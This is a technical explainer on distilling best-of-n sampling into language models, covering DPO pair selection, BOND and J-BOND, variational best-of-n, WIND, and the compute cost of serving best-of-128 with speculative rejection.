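Xiao and colleagues found that best-against-worst pairs don't keep improving as more samples are drawn, even though the best answer does. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on the best and worst of n samples, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Training loss kept falling towards a floor as n grew, so the model was fitting the pairs more easily even after its win rate began to drop.

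To find the cause, they drew 200 samples per prompt and selected seven from each set: the best, the worst, and those with rewards closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, where μ is the mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairs. Results were best when the chosen answer was at the maximum or at μ + 2σ and the rejected answer was at μ − 2σ. A smaller experiment with 400 samples shows the effect of the rejected answer when the chosen one is always the best.

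| Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the position μ − 2σ, but the table supports a looser rule. Positions from the mean down to μ − 2σ worked about equally well, and avoiding the very worst answers and those nearly as good as the chosen one mattered most.

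Xiao and colleagues' theoretical explanation is less convincing than their results. They argue that the reward gap between the best and worst samples grows in proportion to √(log n), which saturates the DPO loss and weakens the learning signal. But the loss depends on DPO's implicit rewards, which are zero for every pair when training starts, and not on the reward model's scores. A more plausible explanation is that the worst of several hundred samples is often obviously defective, so the model can separate the pair without learning much about what makes a good answer better than an ordinary one. The very low training loss fits this explanation, though Xiao and colleagues didn't examine the worst answers to check.

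Their practical recipe uses the best of all n samples as the chosen answer and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They use the worst of five to approximate μ − 2σ, although with normally distributed scores it would average about μ − 1.2σ. With this recipe, results generally improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct between 100 and 200. Using μ − 2σ directly at n = 400 gave a win rate about four points higher than with five samples, but required generating 80 times as many samples. *BEACON* (2025) tries to reduce this sampling by deciding for each prompt when to stop, with a minimum of 3 answers and a maximum of 16.

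### Pairing the best with a random answer

A developer can also pair the best answer with a random one. This avoids the extreme bottom of the range and has a closer mathematical connection to best-of-n. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out what DPO learns when chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_chosen and π_rejected. The optimum is

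π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_chosen(y)/π_rejected(y))^(1/β)

If the chosen answer is the best of n and the rejected answer is a fresh sample from the reference model, the ratio is n · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and with β = 1 DPO's optimum is exactly the best-of-n distribution. With a smaller β, the weight is Q(y) to the power (n − 1)/β, which corresponds to best-of-n with a larger n. At β = 0.1, pairs built from the best of eight would lead DPO towards best-of-71.

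If the rejected answer is instead the worst of a separate batch of n, the weight is [Q/(1 − Q)] to the power (n − 1)/β. This weight grows without limit as Q approaches 1, like the one Haldar and colleagues derived for ranked lists of two.

Both results assume that the two answers are independent, so the "chosen" answer is sometimes the worse one. A fresh sample beats the best of eight one time in nine. These reversed pairs limit how far DPO pushes the answers' probabilities apart. Developers normally take both answers from the same batch, where the chosen one always has the higher score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, proved that training a Bradley-Terry reward model on such pairs has no finite optimum unless something limits the scores. With such a limit, the learned margins approach those of the independent case as n grows. The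 difference is at most proportional to 1/(n − 1) for best-against-random pairs and shrinks exponentially for best-against-worst pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues also explain why a large n can hurt a reward model. As n grows, best-against-worst data shrinks towards a single comparison between the very best and very worst answers, with little evidence about those in between. Connectivity, their measure of how much of the range the comparisons cover, can fall exponentially with n. A large n also helps in one way, because the difference between the scores the model should give two answers grows in proportion to n, so the model can make larger errors and still rank them correctly.

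Which effect is larger depends on the number of labelled pairs. In a synthetic test, a larger n was better when pairs were few. From 8,192 pairs upwards, n = 2 did at least as well as any larger n, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than n = 8. On real prompts, with answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, n = 2 became as accurate as larger n as the number of pairs grew, but never more accurate. Training on 8,192 pairs with n = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with n = 16 and needed half as many generated answers. Pairing the best answer with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when data was scarce, and about as well when it was plentiful.

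Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise a large n when labels are expensive and a small n when generation is expensive. They tested only reward models, not how these effects carry over to a language model trained on the same pairs.

### Which answer in the pair matters more

Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. They ran DPO on a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, using five existing answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, which a reward model had sorted from best to worst. Before DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. With the worst answer always rejected, the win rate after DPO rose from 25.8% when the chosen answer came from the second-lowest tier to 36.5% when it was the best. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always chose the best answer and changed the rejected one.

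Another experiment kept the chosen answers the same and swapped the rejected ones to change only the reward gap. Training on pairs with a larger gap gained only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Khaki and others, in which best-against-random and best-against-worst pairs performed similarly on several tasks.

This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, who found that the choice of rejected answer made a difference of seven points or more. The number of samples likely explains the discrepancy. Pan and colleagues chose from five answers, and the worst of five is seldom extreme. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave them the highest win rate. The rejected answer probably matters little as long as it is clearly worse than the chosen one but not an outlier.

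Pan and colleagues make the stronger claim that, when the rejected answers come from the model as it trains, DPO with a small β reduces approximately to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers with a mild KL penalty. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

Gui and colleagues, by contrast, gained almost nothing from fine-tuning on winners. Undertraining may explain part of the difference, and the source of the winners probably explains the rest. Pan and colleagues used answers from existing datasets and from other models, so imitation could teach the model something new. The best of eight samples from the model itself is, in most respects, an answer it would already have given. The losing answer therefore seems more valuable for best-of-n distillation, where all the samples come from the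 reference model, than Pan and colleagues' results suggest.

DPO improves when the preferred answers are better ones sampled from the model itself, but the gains can be small. Kim and colleagues replaced the preferred answers in UltraFeedback with the top-scoring samples from the model they were about to train. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data. A second round, with new samples from the improved model, raised this to 58.6%.

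### Sampling closer to the target policy

A developer can also change which samples are available for pairing. DPO aims for the exponential tilt, but its training pairs usually come from the reference model or other models and may include few answers like those the tilt would produce. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, a 2023 paper led by Tianqi Liu, who also led the LiPO work, addresses this before training starts by drawing samples that approximately follow the tilt.

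The method draws answers from the reference model and keeps each with probability

exp((r(y) − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest reward for that prompt. The surviving answers then follow the exponential tilt. The reward model then labels pairs of surviving answers, and the language model trains on them with DPO or a similar loss. This is rejection sampling in the statistical sense, not fine-tuning on winners.

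The four answers about floating ice had rewards of 1.9, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.8. With β = 1, the method would always keep the first and would keep the others with probabilities of 45%, 20% and 7%. β controls how selective the method is, as n does in best-of-n. The method keeps everything when β is very large, so the samples follow the reference model, and keeps only the top answer when β is near zero, as best-of-n does.

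The true maximum reward is unknown, so in practice the method uses the highest reward in the batch instead, and its samples match the tilted distribution only approximately. The method also discards most samples when β is small. If scores are normally distributed and β is half a standard deviation, it keeps only about 4 or 5 of every 100 draws.

*Ada-RS* (2026) applies rejection to whole pairs. It trains models to decide when a question needs extended reasoning, so only half the candidates for each prompt use it. A random acceptance rule then selects pairs for DPO based on their rewards. The loss also includes a likelihood term to keep DPO stable, similar to the one BoNBoN adds to its pair loss.

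## Matching the whole best-of-n distribution (BOND, 2024)

BoNBoN's pair loss matches the best-of-n distribution only on average, and DPO matches it only if the two answers in each pair are independent, which they rarely are. BOND (best-of-n distillation), developed by Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is more direct. The best-of-n distribution has an exact formula, so they could estimate how far the model's distribution was from it and train the model to reduce that distance. They first had to choose how to measure the distance.

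### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to compare a model π with the best-of-n distribution π_n. The forward KL, KL(π_n ‖ π), averages over the answers that best-of-n returns, and it is large if the model rarely writes some of them. The backward KL, KL(π ‖ π_n), averages over the model's own answers, and it is large if the model writes answers that best-of-n would almost never return. Both are zero when the model matches π_n exactly, but trained models never do, and the two divergences can rank them differently.

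As an invented example, suppose best-of-n usually gives one of two good explanations of why ice floats and rarely gives a wrong answer. One model has learned both explanations but still makes many mistakes, while another has learned mostly one of them.

| | First explanation | Second explanation | Wrong answers | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
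| Spread-out model | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Concentrated model | 97% | 2% | 1% | 1.26 | 0.59 |

The spread-out model scores better on forward KL even though it is wrong 30% of the time, while the concentrated model scores better on backward KL despite almost never producing one of the good explanations. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes the same trade-off for fine-tuning in general.

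The two directions also lead to different training methods. Minimizing the forward KL is supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, as in RAFT. For the backward KL, inserting the best-of-n density gives

KL(π ‖ π_n) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (n − 1) · E[log Q(y)] − log n, with y drawn from π

Minimizing this is the log-quantile RLHF problem that best-of-n solves, so a policy-gradient algorithm can do the training. It draws an answer from the model and computes its return,

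log Q(y) − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) / (n − 1)

It then raises the answer's log-probability if the return is above a baseline and lowers it if below. BOND uses the average return of the other answers in the batch as the baseline, which reduces noise.

Before training, when π equals π_ref, the forward KL is 1.20 nats for n = 8 and the backward KL is n − 1 − log n, or 4.92 nats. For n = 128, they are 3.86 and 122 nats. The backward KL is large because the reference model writes poor answers that best-of-128 would almost never return. The worst tenth of its answers accounts for about a third of the log-quantile penalty.

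Sessa and colleagues minimize a weighted average of the two directions, called the Jeffreys divergence, with equal weights in most experiments. In the ice example, the equal average is 0.54 for the spread-out model and 0.92 for the concentrated one. They tested the mixture on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The reference model was a fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, and the reward came from another T5 that judged whether the article supported the summary. With n = 8, the equal mixture lowered both divergences, which neither direction did alone. It also raised the average log-quantile about as much as the backward KL alone, and more than the forward KL alone. The results were similar for n = 4 and n = 16.

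### Estimating quantiles from a few samples

The forward term needs only best-of-n samples, but the backward term needs the quantile Q(y) of every answer the model writes. Nobody can compute this exactly for a language model, so BOND estimates it by drawing k answers to the same prompt from the reference model and taking the fraction that score no higher than y. Sessa and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt in training and 32 in evaluation.

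If 14 of 16 reference answers score no higher, the estimate is 0.875, with a standard error of about 0.08. One more would have made it 0.94. The best-of-n formula multiplies the logarithm of the quantile by n − 1, so that single answer changes the target log-probability by 0.5 nats for n = 8 and by 8.8 nats for n = 128. An answer that scores below all 16 has an estimated quantile of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so any implementation also needs a floor. (One line in the paper gives the reward as the quantile itself, but the derivation and the final algorithm use its logarithm.)

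An alternative is to train a second network to predict the quantile. Sessa and colleagues initialized this network from the reference model and trained it to classify whether a fresh reference answer would score no higher than the given one. It needed only one reference answer per prompt at each step because it could learn from similar prompts. BOND worked about as well with this network as with 16 samples.

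### Seven rounds of best-of-2

A large n makes both terms harder to estimate, because errors in the quantile grow with n and each training example for the forward term requires n generations. BOND avoids this by repeatedly distilling the best-of-n distribution for a small n.

If a response is at quantile u among the reference model's answers, it is at quantile uⁿ among best-of-n answers, because all n draws must score no higher. Taking the best of n from that distribution raises the quantile to the power n again:

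(uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²)

Taking the best of n answers from a best-of-n distribution gives the best-of-n² distribution. After M rounds, the result is best-of-n^M, so seven exact rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-128. The median answer would then outscore about 99.5% of the reference model's answers. The identity also holds when individual responses have positive probability, as long as a fixed rule orders ties. A knockout tournament works the same way, but one with 128 entrants needs 128 samples for every answer. Training the model after each round needs only two samples per example in each round, or 14 per example in total.

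The saving depends on each round being exact, which doesn't happen in practice. Seven rounds would give best-of-61 if each were equivalent to only best-of-1.8, and best-of-17 if each were equivalent to best-of-1.5. In RAFT, about ten real rounds fell well short of one perfect round, which suggests that such losses can be severe.

In practice, training stops before the model fits its target, the quantile estimates are noisy, and the model has to generalize to prompts it never trained on. Errors also carry over from one round to the next. If the first round nearly eliminates a good answer, the second round will rarely sample it and so has little chance to restore it. Actual best-of-128 sampling avoids this problem because it always draws from the original model.

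Sessa and colleagues tested the iteration on the XSum task by replacing the anchor, the model whose best-of-n distribution BOND tries to match, with the current model every 1,000 training steps. Ordinary BOND with n = 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped improving, sooner for smaller n. The iterative version kept improving with n = 2 and improved faster with n = 4. At the same KL divergence from the original model, it reached about the same average log-quantile as ordinary BOND. This supports iteration as a way to keep improving without needing extra KL divergence to reach a given log-quantile. The researchers didn't test whether the model after M rounds matched best-of-n^M, which the identity predicts.

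### J-BOND: three samples per prompt

Generating sixteen reference answers per prompt is slow, because generating text takes most of the time in this kind of training. The practical version of the method, J-BOND, draws only three answers per prompt at each step, one from the model in training and two from the anchor. It treats best-of-2 from the anchor as the target.

The forward term fine-tunes the model on the better of the two anchor answers. In the backward term, J-BOND replaces the log-quantile with a simpler reward, because two answers are too few to estimate the quantile usefully. The model's answer gets −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise. Suppose the anchor's answers about floating ice score 0.3 and 1.1. The forward term trains the model on the answer that scored 1.1. In the backward term, a model answer that scores −0.8 gets −2.77,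 and one that scores 0.5 gets zero.

The value −log 16 is calibrated at the median. An answer at quantile q of the anchor's distribution loses to both anchor answers with probability (1 − q)². At the median this probability is 1/4, so a penalty of a gives an average reward of a/4. Setting this equal to the correct log-quantile reward, log 0.5, gives a = 4 · log 0.5 = −log 16. At other quantiles the two rewards differ.

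| Quantile under the anchor | Log-quantile reward | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 25% | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 75% | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The approximation is poor for the very worst answers, but this hardly changes the target. With continuous rewards, the optimum of the backward term alone weights each anchor answer by exp(−2.77 · (1 − q)²). That distribution wins 67.6% of comparisons with the anchor and is 0.21 nats from it, compared with 66.7% and 0.19 nats for true best-of-2. The main drawback of the crude reward is therefore noise. A median answer receives −2.77 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise.

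J-BOND also replaces the periodic anchor updates with a moving average. After each step the anchor's weights become

(1 − η) · anchor weights + η · model weights

With η = 0.02, the anchor follows the model about as fast as if it were fully updated every 50 steps. An optional extra KL penalty of strength γ keeps the model closer to the anchor. Because the anchor moves continuously, J-BOND has no distinct rounds and no fixed n. The developer controls how far the model moves from its starting point by choosing when to stop training.

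### Results on Gemma models

The larger experiments used Google's Gemma models, with a previously trained reward model and a set of conversational prompts. On Gemma 7B, training with the moving-average anchor gave the same reward as updating the anchor every 50 steps, but kept the model closer to the reference model. On Gemma 2B, a larger η made the reward rise faster. Raising γ from 0 to 2 made the model change more slowly and improved the reward at a given KL divergence.

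They then compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, applied to the ordinary RLHF objective with penalty strengths β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. REINFORCE's reward stayed low when the penalty was strong, and the model moved far from its starting point when the penalty was weak. J-BOND's reward kept rising during training, and its trade-off between reward and KL divergence was better than that of any REINFORCE run. Its KL divergence rose almost linearly. Repeated best-of-2 would produce a similar pattern, since each doubling of n adds nearly the same amount of KL divergence.

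The comparison favours J-BOND as a whole but doesn't show which part helps, because J-BOND differs from the REINFORCE baseline in its reward, its moving anchor and its supervised term on the better anchor answer. A REINFORCE run with a moving anchor might have narrowed the gap. The rewards also come from the same reward model that was used to train J-BOND, so they don't show whether people would prefer its answers.

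None of these experiments compares a trained model with best-of-n sampling at large n. The XSum experiments measured divergence from the best-of-n distribution only for n = 4, 8 and 16, and the iterative runs and Gemma experiments have no sampled best-of-n baseline. BOND is well supported as an alternative to standard RLHF, but the paper has no direct evidence that a single answer from a BOND-trained model is as good as the best of 128 samples.

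### Released models

Google used J-BOND to fine-tune the 2B and 7B versions of Gemma 1.1, the 2B and 9B versions of RecurrentGemma, and CodeGemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that Gemma 1.1 7B beat the open model Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on safety and instruction following. The two models differ in far more than their final training stage, so the comparison is weak evidence of J-BOND's effect.

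According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025), the later instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, learned first from a large teacher model and then through reinforcement learning "based on improved versions of BOND", WARM and WARP. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several trained policies. The rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from running code the models wrote, and from known answers to mathematics problems.

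On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338, compared with 1220 for Gemma 2 27B. Under the standard Elo formula, people would prefer Gemma 3's answer about 66% of the time. Google also changed the architecture, pre-training data, teacher and rewards, and the Gemma 3 report doesn't isolate BOND's contribution.

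The report also does not describe the improvements to BOND. Some change was probably necessary for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. The original J-BOND penalizes a wrong answer only if both anchor answers are right. If the anchor solves a problem 10% of the time, both are right in only 1% of draws, so the model would learn almost nothing from the backward term. The forward term would be more useful, because 19% of pairs contain at least one correct answer.

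Google released the Gemma 4 models in April 2026. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, says that Google describes the models' post-training as similar to Gemma 3's. This makes it likely, but doesn't confirm, that some form of BOND is still in use.

Distillation also ties the model to the rewards used in training. As Dai and Du point out, a method that does its computation at inference can switch to a new verifier without retraining, whereas a distilled model must be trained again.

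### Variational best-of-n

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, developed a similar method at the same time as BOND and did compare it with sampled best-of-n. Their method minimizes only the backward KL, using PPO with a fixed reference model and the log of the best-of-n probability as the reward. A simpler objective with just the log-quantile and a KL penalty worked about as well. This agrees with BOND's experiments, where the correction for repeated samples made little difference.

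BOND estimated the quantiles before training, with 200 reference answers per prompt, and reused the estimates in every run. In this setup n is only a setting in the formula, so raising it from 8 to 512 requires no extra samples. In a test with n = 10, estimates from only 32 answers per prompt were still competitive and took ten minutes to prepare on one GPU.

Raising n without drawing more samples works only up to a point, because 200 answers are too few to distinguish the very best response from one at the 99.5% quantile. At n = 100, the best-of-n density is 1.6 times as high at the top as at that quantile, so the error is tolerable, but at n = 512 it is 13 times as high. Amini and colleagues checked their estimates with a statistical test and found that the distributions from 250 and 600 answers were indistinguishable on all 5,000 prompts. The test is not very sensitive, though, and flagged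 only 6% of prompts when they used five answers. It also measures the largest gap anywhere in the distribution, while best-of-n with a large n depends on small differences at the top.

Their first experiment trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and n up to 512. Sampled best-of-n performed best. To compare the trained models, the researchers ran each method 32 or 33 times with different settings and found the runs that no other trained model beat on both reward and KL divergence, then did the same for win rate and KL divergence. The table shows each method's share of these runs.

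| Method | Win rate and KL | Average reward and KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n winners also did badly because it moved the model too far from the reference for the reward it gained, whereas in the BoNBoN experiments the same loss had hardly improved the model. BoNBoN's weak result may be partly due to the large values of n, at which its target gap depends almost entirely on making the worst answers less likely.

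The second experiment is closer to the best-of-128 comparison. Amini and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts about relationships, with n = 100 for both the trained model and sampled best-of-n. A larger reward model that was not used in training scored the summaries. Sampled best-of-n had the highest win rate and the highest average reward at all four sampling temperatures. Variational best-of-n came closest to it among the trained methods. It clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and was about level with it at 0.75 and 1. The results were mostly similar on posts about other subjects.

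The paper plots these results without listing the averages, but it gives scores for individual summaries. For one post at temperature 0.5, the reference model's summary scored 3.08, PPO's 4.59, variational best-of-n's 6.79 and sampled best-of-n's 9.18. At temperature 0.25, the variational summary of the same post scored slightly higher than the sampled one, 7.39 against 7.14. A single post can't establish the size of the gap, and sampled best-of-n scored higher on average at both temperatures.

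Some of the gap may come from the training settings. The paper's text gives n = 100 for variational best-of-n, but its list of settings gives β = 0.05, which corresponds to n = 21 by the paper's formula, n = 1/β + 1. If training used that value, the model's target distribution had a 95.5% win rate, and the model was compared with a distribution at 99.0%. The comparison is still the most direct test of distillation against sampling at a large n, and the trained model's single answer came second.

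### Where repeated distillation ends

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to show where repeated best-of-n distillation would converge if every round were exact. In its game, two players each choose a response distribution, and a player's payoff is the average logarithm of the probability that its response scores at least as high as the opponent's. Repeated best-of-n converges to a Nash equilibrium of this game, a pair of distributions where neither player can raise its payoff by changing only its own.

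Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, the model at equilibrium always gives an answer with the highest possible score. The iteration formula gives the same result, since n^M grows without limit. If the reward model overrates some answer, repeated distillation would eventually find it.

Yang, Mei and colleagues also studied a version that blends the new model with the previous one and the original reference model after each round. Its limit is the equilibrium of the same game with a KL penalty of strength β. For continuous rewards, the earlier formulas give this limit explicitly. If the current model follows best-of-m, the next one does too, with a new value of m that need not be a whole number. The sequence settles at

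m = β / (β − 1)

if β is above 1. If β is 1 or less, m grows without limit and the penalty fails to stop the model from reaching the top-scoring answer. To end at best-of-128, β has to be 1.008. Matching best-of-128 of a fixed reference model takes a β of only 0.008. The game needs a penalty 128 times as strong because the opponent improves along with the model.

J-BOND's moving-average anchor makes it behave more like the version without a penalty. Both of its KL terms hold the model near the anchor, but the anchor keeps moving, and nothing pulls the model back to the original reference model. This would explain why its KL divergence kept rising, and it means that when training stops matters.

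The researchers' own method, WIND, drops the logarithm and uses the win rate as the payoff. Training then takes less compute, because a single comparison with an opponent's answer gives an unbiased estimate of the win rate, whereas estimating its logarithm takes many comparisons. WIND therefore draws only two answers per prompt. Its equilibrium is also unique whenever β is positive.

Yang, Mei and colleagues proved that the two games' equilibria become nearly identical as β approaches zero, and confirmed this in a small simulation with 100 equally likely responses. But the bound depends on the probability of the best response under the reference model. For a long answer, that probability might be 10⁻³⁰, which would make the bound uninformative unless β were even smaller. The theorem relates the methods, but it doesn't guarantee that WIND approximates repeated best-of-n for a real language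 model.

The WIND experiments trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds, each with 20,000 prompts. The baselines were SPPO, another self-play method, and the WIND paper's own variant of J-BOND. GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose a sensible ending for a sentence.

| Method | MT-Bench, round 1 | MT-Bench, round 3 | GSM8K, round 3 | HellaSwag, round 3 |
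|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIND | 7.99 | 8.20 | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| SPPO | 8.03 | 7.91 | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| J-BOND variant | 7.86 | 7.78 | 76.1% | 77.4% |

WIND improved in every round, while the J-BOND variant's MT-Bench score fell slightly. WIND also spent much less time generating training data. These results suggest that repeated distillation doesn't always improve a model, but they are weak evidence against J-BOND as Google used it. The variant ran inside another method's code, with a different judge and model, and the gaps on an 80-question test are small. The table also leaves out the untrained Llama model and best-of-n sampling, so readers can compare the three training methods but can't tell how much any of them gained or how close they came to matching best-of-n sampling.

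## What best-of-128 costs to serve

Best-of-128 generates 128 answers for every query, and the computation and memory use of best-of-n grow almost in proportion to n. The user may wait hardly any longer than for a single answer, though, because the samples can be generated in parallel. RRHF and BOND draw their samples during training, so the finished model generates only one answer per query.

### The cost of one answer

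Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes 500-token answers and a reward model of the same size scores them. Reading or writing a token takes about 14 billion arithmetic operations, two per parameter. During generation, the model also stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, which takes about 0.52 megabytes per token in the original LLaMA 7B layout.

| | Single answer | Best-of-128 |
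|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 500 | 64,000 |
| Arithmetic for generation | 7 trillion operations | 896 trillion |
| Arithmetic for scoring | none | 896 trillion |
| Key-value cache | 0.26 GB | 34 GB |

Generating 128 answers takes 128 times as much compute as generating one, and scoring them doubles that total, though a reward model with 1 billion parameters would add only 14%. Scoring takes much less time than generation for the same amount of compute, because a reward model can process all 500 tokens of an answer at once, while the language model generates them one at a time.

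Some newer reward models lose this advantage. *C2* (2026) reports that reward models of about 8 billion parameters that reason in text before judging took 1.6 to 2.0 seconds per example on one A100 GPU. At that speed, scoring 128 answers one at a time would take more than three minutes. Process reward models also need a lot of compute because they score each step of a solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the compute they need grows with the number of steps as well as the number of candidates.

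The prompt reduces the compute best-of-128 needs relative to a single answer, since the software can process it once and reuse the result for all 128 samples. With a 500-token prompt and 500-token answers, a single answer involves 1,000 tokens and best-of-128 involves 64,500, so the ratio falls from 128 to 64.5. For a 500-token summary of a 10,000-token document, the ratio is only about 7, before counting the extra work of attending to a long text.

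### Memory and waiting time

The cache, the two models' weights and some working space nearly fill a large GPU. Sun, Haider and colleagues could generate at most 120 answers together on one H100 with 80 GB of memory (*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, 2024). To generate more, a developer has to add GPUs or run several batches in turn, which multiplies the waiting time.

Up to that limit, extra samples add little delay on an idle machine. Each generation step reads all the model's weights from memory, whether it produces one token or 128, and with few samples this reading takes most of the time. On a busy server, however, other users' requests would fill the same capacity, so generating the 127 discarded answers delays those requests.

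*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes how larger batches become slower in practice. Some samples may have to queue, running more samples together can lengthen each step, and the batch finishes only when its longest answer does. Best-of-n also prevents a chatbot from streaming its answer as it is written, so the user sees nothing until the reward model has scored every candidate.

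### When training pays for itself

Training costs a fixed amount and then saves n − 1 generations on every query. Let P be the number of training prompts, m the number of samples drawn for each, and t the cost of training on a sample divided by the cost of generating it. If the trained model replaces best-of-n, training has paid for itself after Q queries, where

Q = P · m · (1 + t) / (n − 1)

With m = n = 128, the compute saved at inference offsets the sampling alone (t = 0) after 1.008P queries. This is close to P because sampling for P training prompts takes as much compute as serving best-of-128 for P queries, so n almost cancels out. Training on all the samples raises the break-even point to about 4P. A training step needs a forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as much compute, so t is about 3.

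| Plan, with P = 20,000 prompts | Queries needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 128 samples per prompt, sampling cost only | 20,157 |
| 128 samples, training on all of them | 80,630 |
| 8 samples, training on all of them | 5,039 |
| 128 samples, training on all of them, but the model only matches best-of-4 | 3.4 million |

The last row differs from the second only in assuming that the trained model is as good as best-of-4, not best-of-128. This assumption matters most, because the fair comparison is then with serving best-of-4, and training saves three generations per query instead of 127. Such a shortfall is realistic, since RAFT captured only 57% of the gain from best-of-32 sampling. The third row may also overstate the savings, because a model trained on eight samples per prompt may not come close to best-of-128.

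Other factors change the result less. Scoring with an equally large reward model lowers the break-even point from 4P to about 2.5P, because it adds compute to both the training samples and the served answers but not to the training step. If developers train ten times on the same samples to find good settings, the break-even point without scoring rises to about 31P, or 625,000 queries. A service with a million queries a day would pass that point in 15 hours. A researcher who tests a model on a thousand prompts would never reach it, which helps explain why best-of-128 is often used as a baseline but rarely in products.

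Yuan and colleagues report that RRHF took 4 to 6 hours to sample four answers per prompt and another 4 to 6 hours to train on the same hardware. If P is the number of training prompts, serving P queries with best-of-4 would take about as long as the sampling did, and the trained model would need roughly a quarter of that time. The time saved would therefore exceed the time spent on sampling and training after about 2.7P queries, or between 2.2P and 3.3P across the reported ranges. The comparison is fair here because the best RRHF model matched the reward of best-of-4.

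The same figures suggest that t = 3 is too high when compute is measured in GPU-hours. At t = 3, training RRHF on six responses per prompt for three epochs should have taken 13.5 times as long as generating four responses per prompt, but it took about the same time. Training uses the GPU efficiently because it processes all the tokens of a response together, while generation leaves much of the GPU idle, especially with the software of 2023. Faster generation software would bring the ratio closer to 13.5.

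### Stopping weak candidates early

Most of the 64,000 tokens belong to discarded answers, and some of these look weak from the start. Sun and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking how to steal money from a bank account. An answer that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 after its first few words and 8.19 when complete. One that began by explaining how hackers work scored −1.88 and −0.50 at the same points.

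Their method, speculative rejection, uses such early scores to decide which answers to finish:

1. Start far more answers than the GPU could complete, for example 5,000.
2. When the growing cache is about to fill the memory, score all the partial answers with the reward model.
3. Stop a fixed share of them, such as the lower-scoring half, and continue with the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

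In tests on AlpacaFarm prompts with Llama 3 8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach. The method's advertised 16- to 32-fold saving comes from these tests, which compared it with best-of-1,920 to best-of-3,840 rather than best-of-128.

The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo compare each method's answers with those of best-of-120. The table shows win rates corrected for length.

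| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.8% | 59.9% | 53.1% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 77.2% | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| Speculative rejection | 73.3% | 77.9% | 58.8% |

The gain is smallest for the instruction-tuned model, whose shorter answers leave less time for rejection. Oddly, with Llama 3 8B, speculative rejection did far better than best-of-3,840, which it is meant to approximate with less compute. Answers that score well from the first words may have some quality that raises GPT-4's rating but isn't reflected in the final score, though Sun and colleagues don't investigate this.

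Another experiment scored responses by the language model's own average log-probability per token. Speculative rejection took about as much GPU time as best-of-120 for Llama 3 8B and about 2.4 times as much for the Instruct version. In both cases, its result was close to or better than that of best-of-3,840. The method is therefore best seen as a way to get better results from the GPU time that best-of-120 uses.

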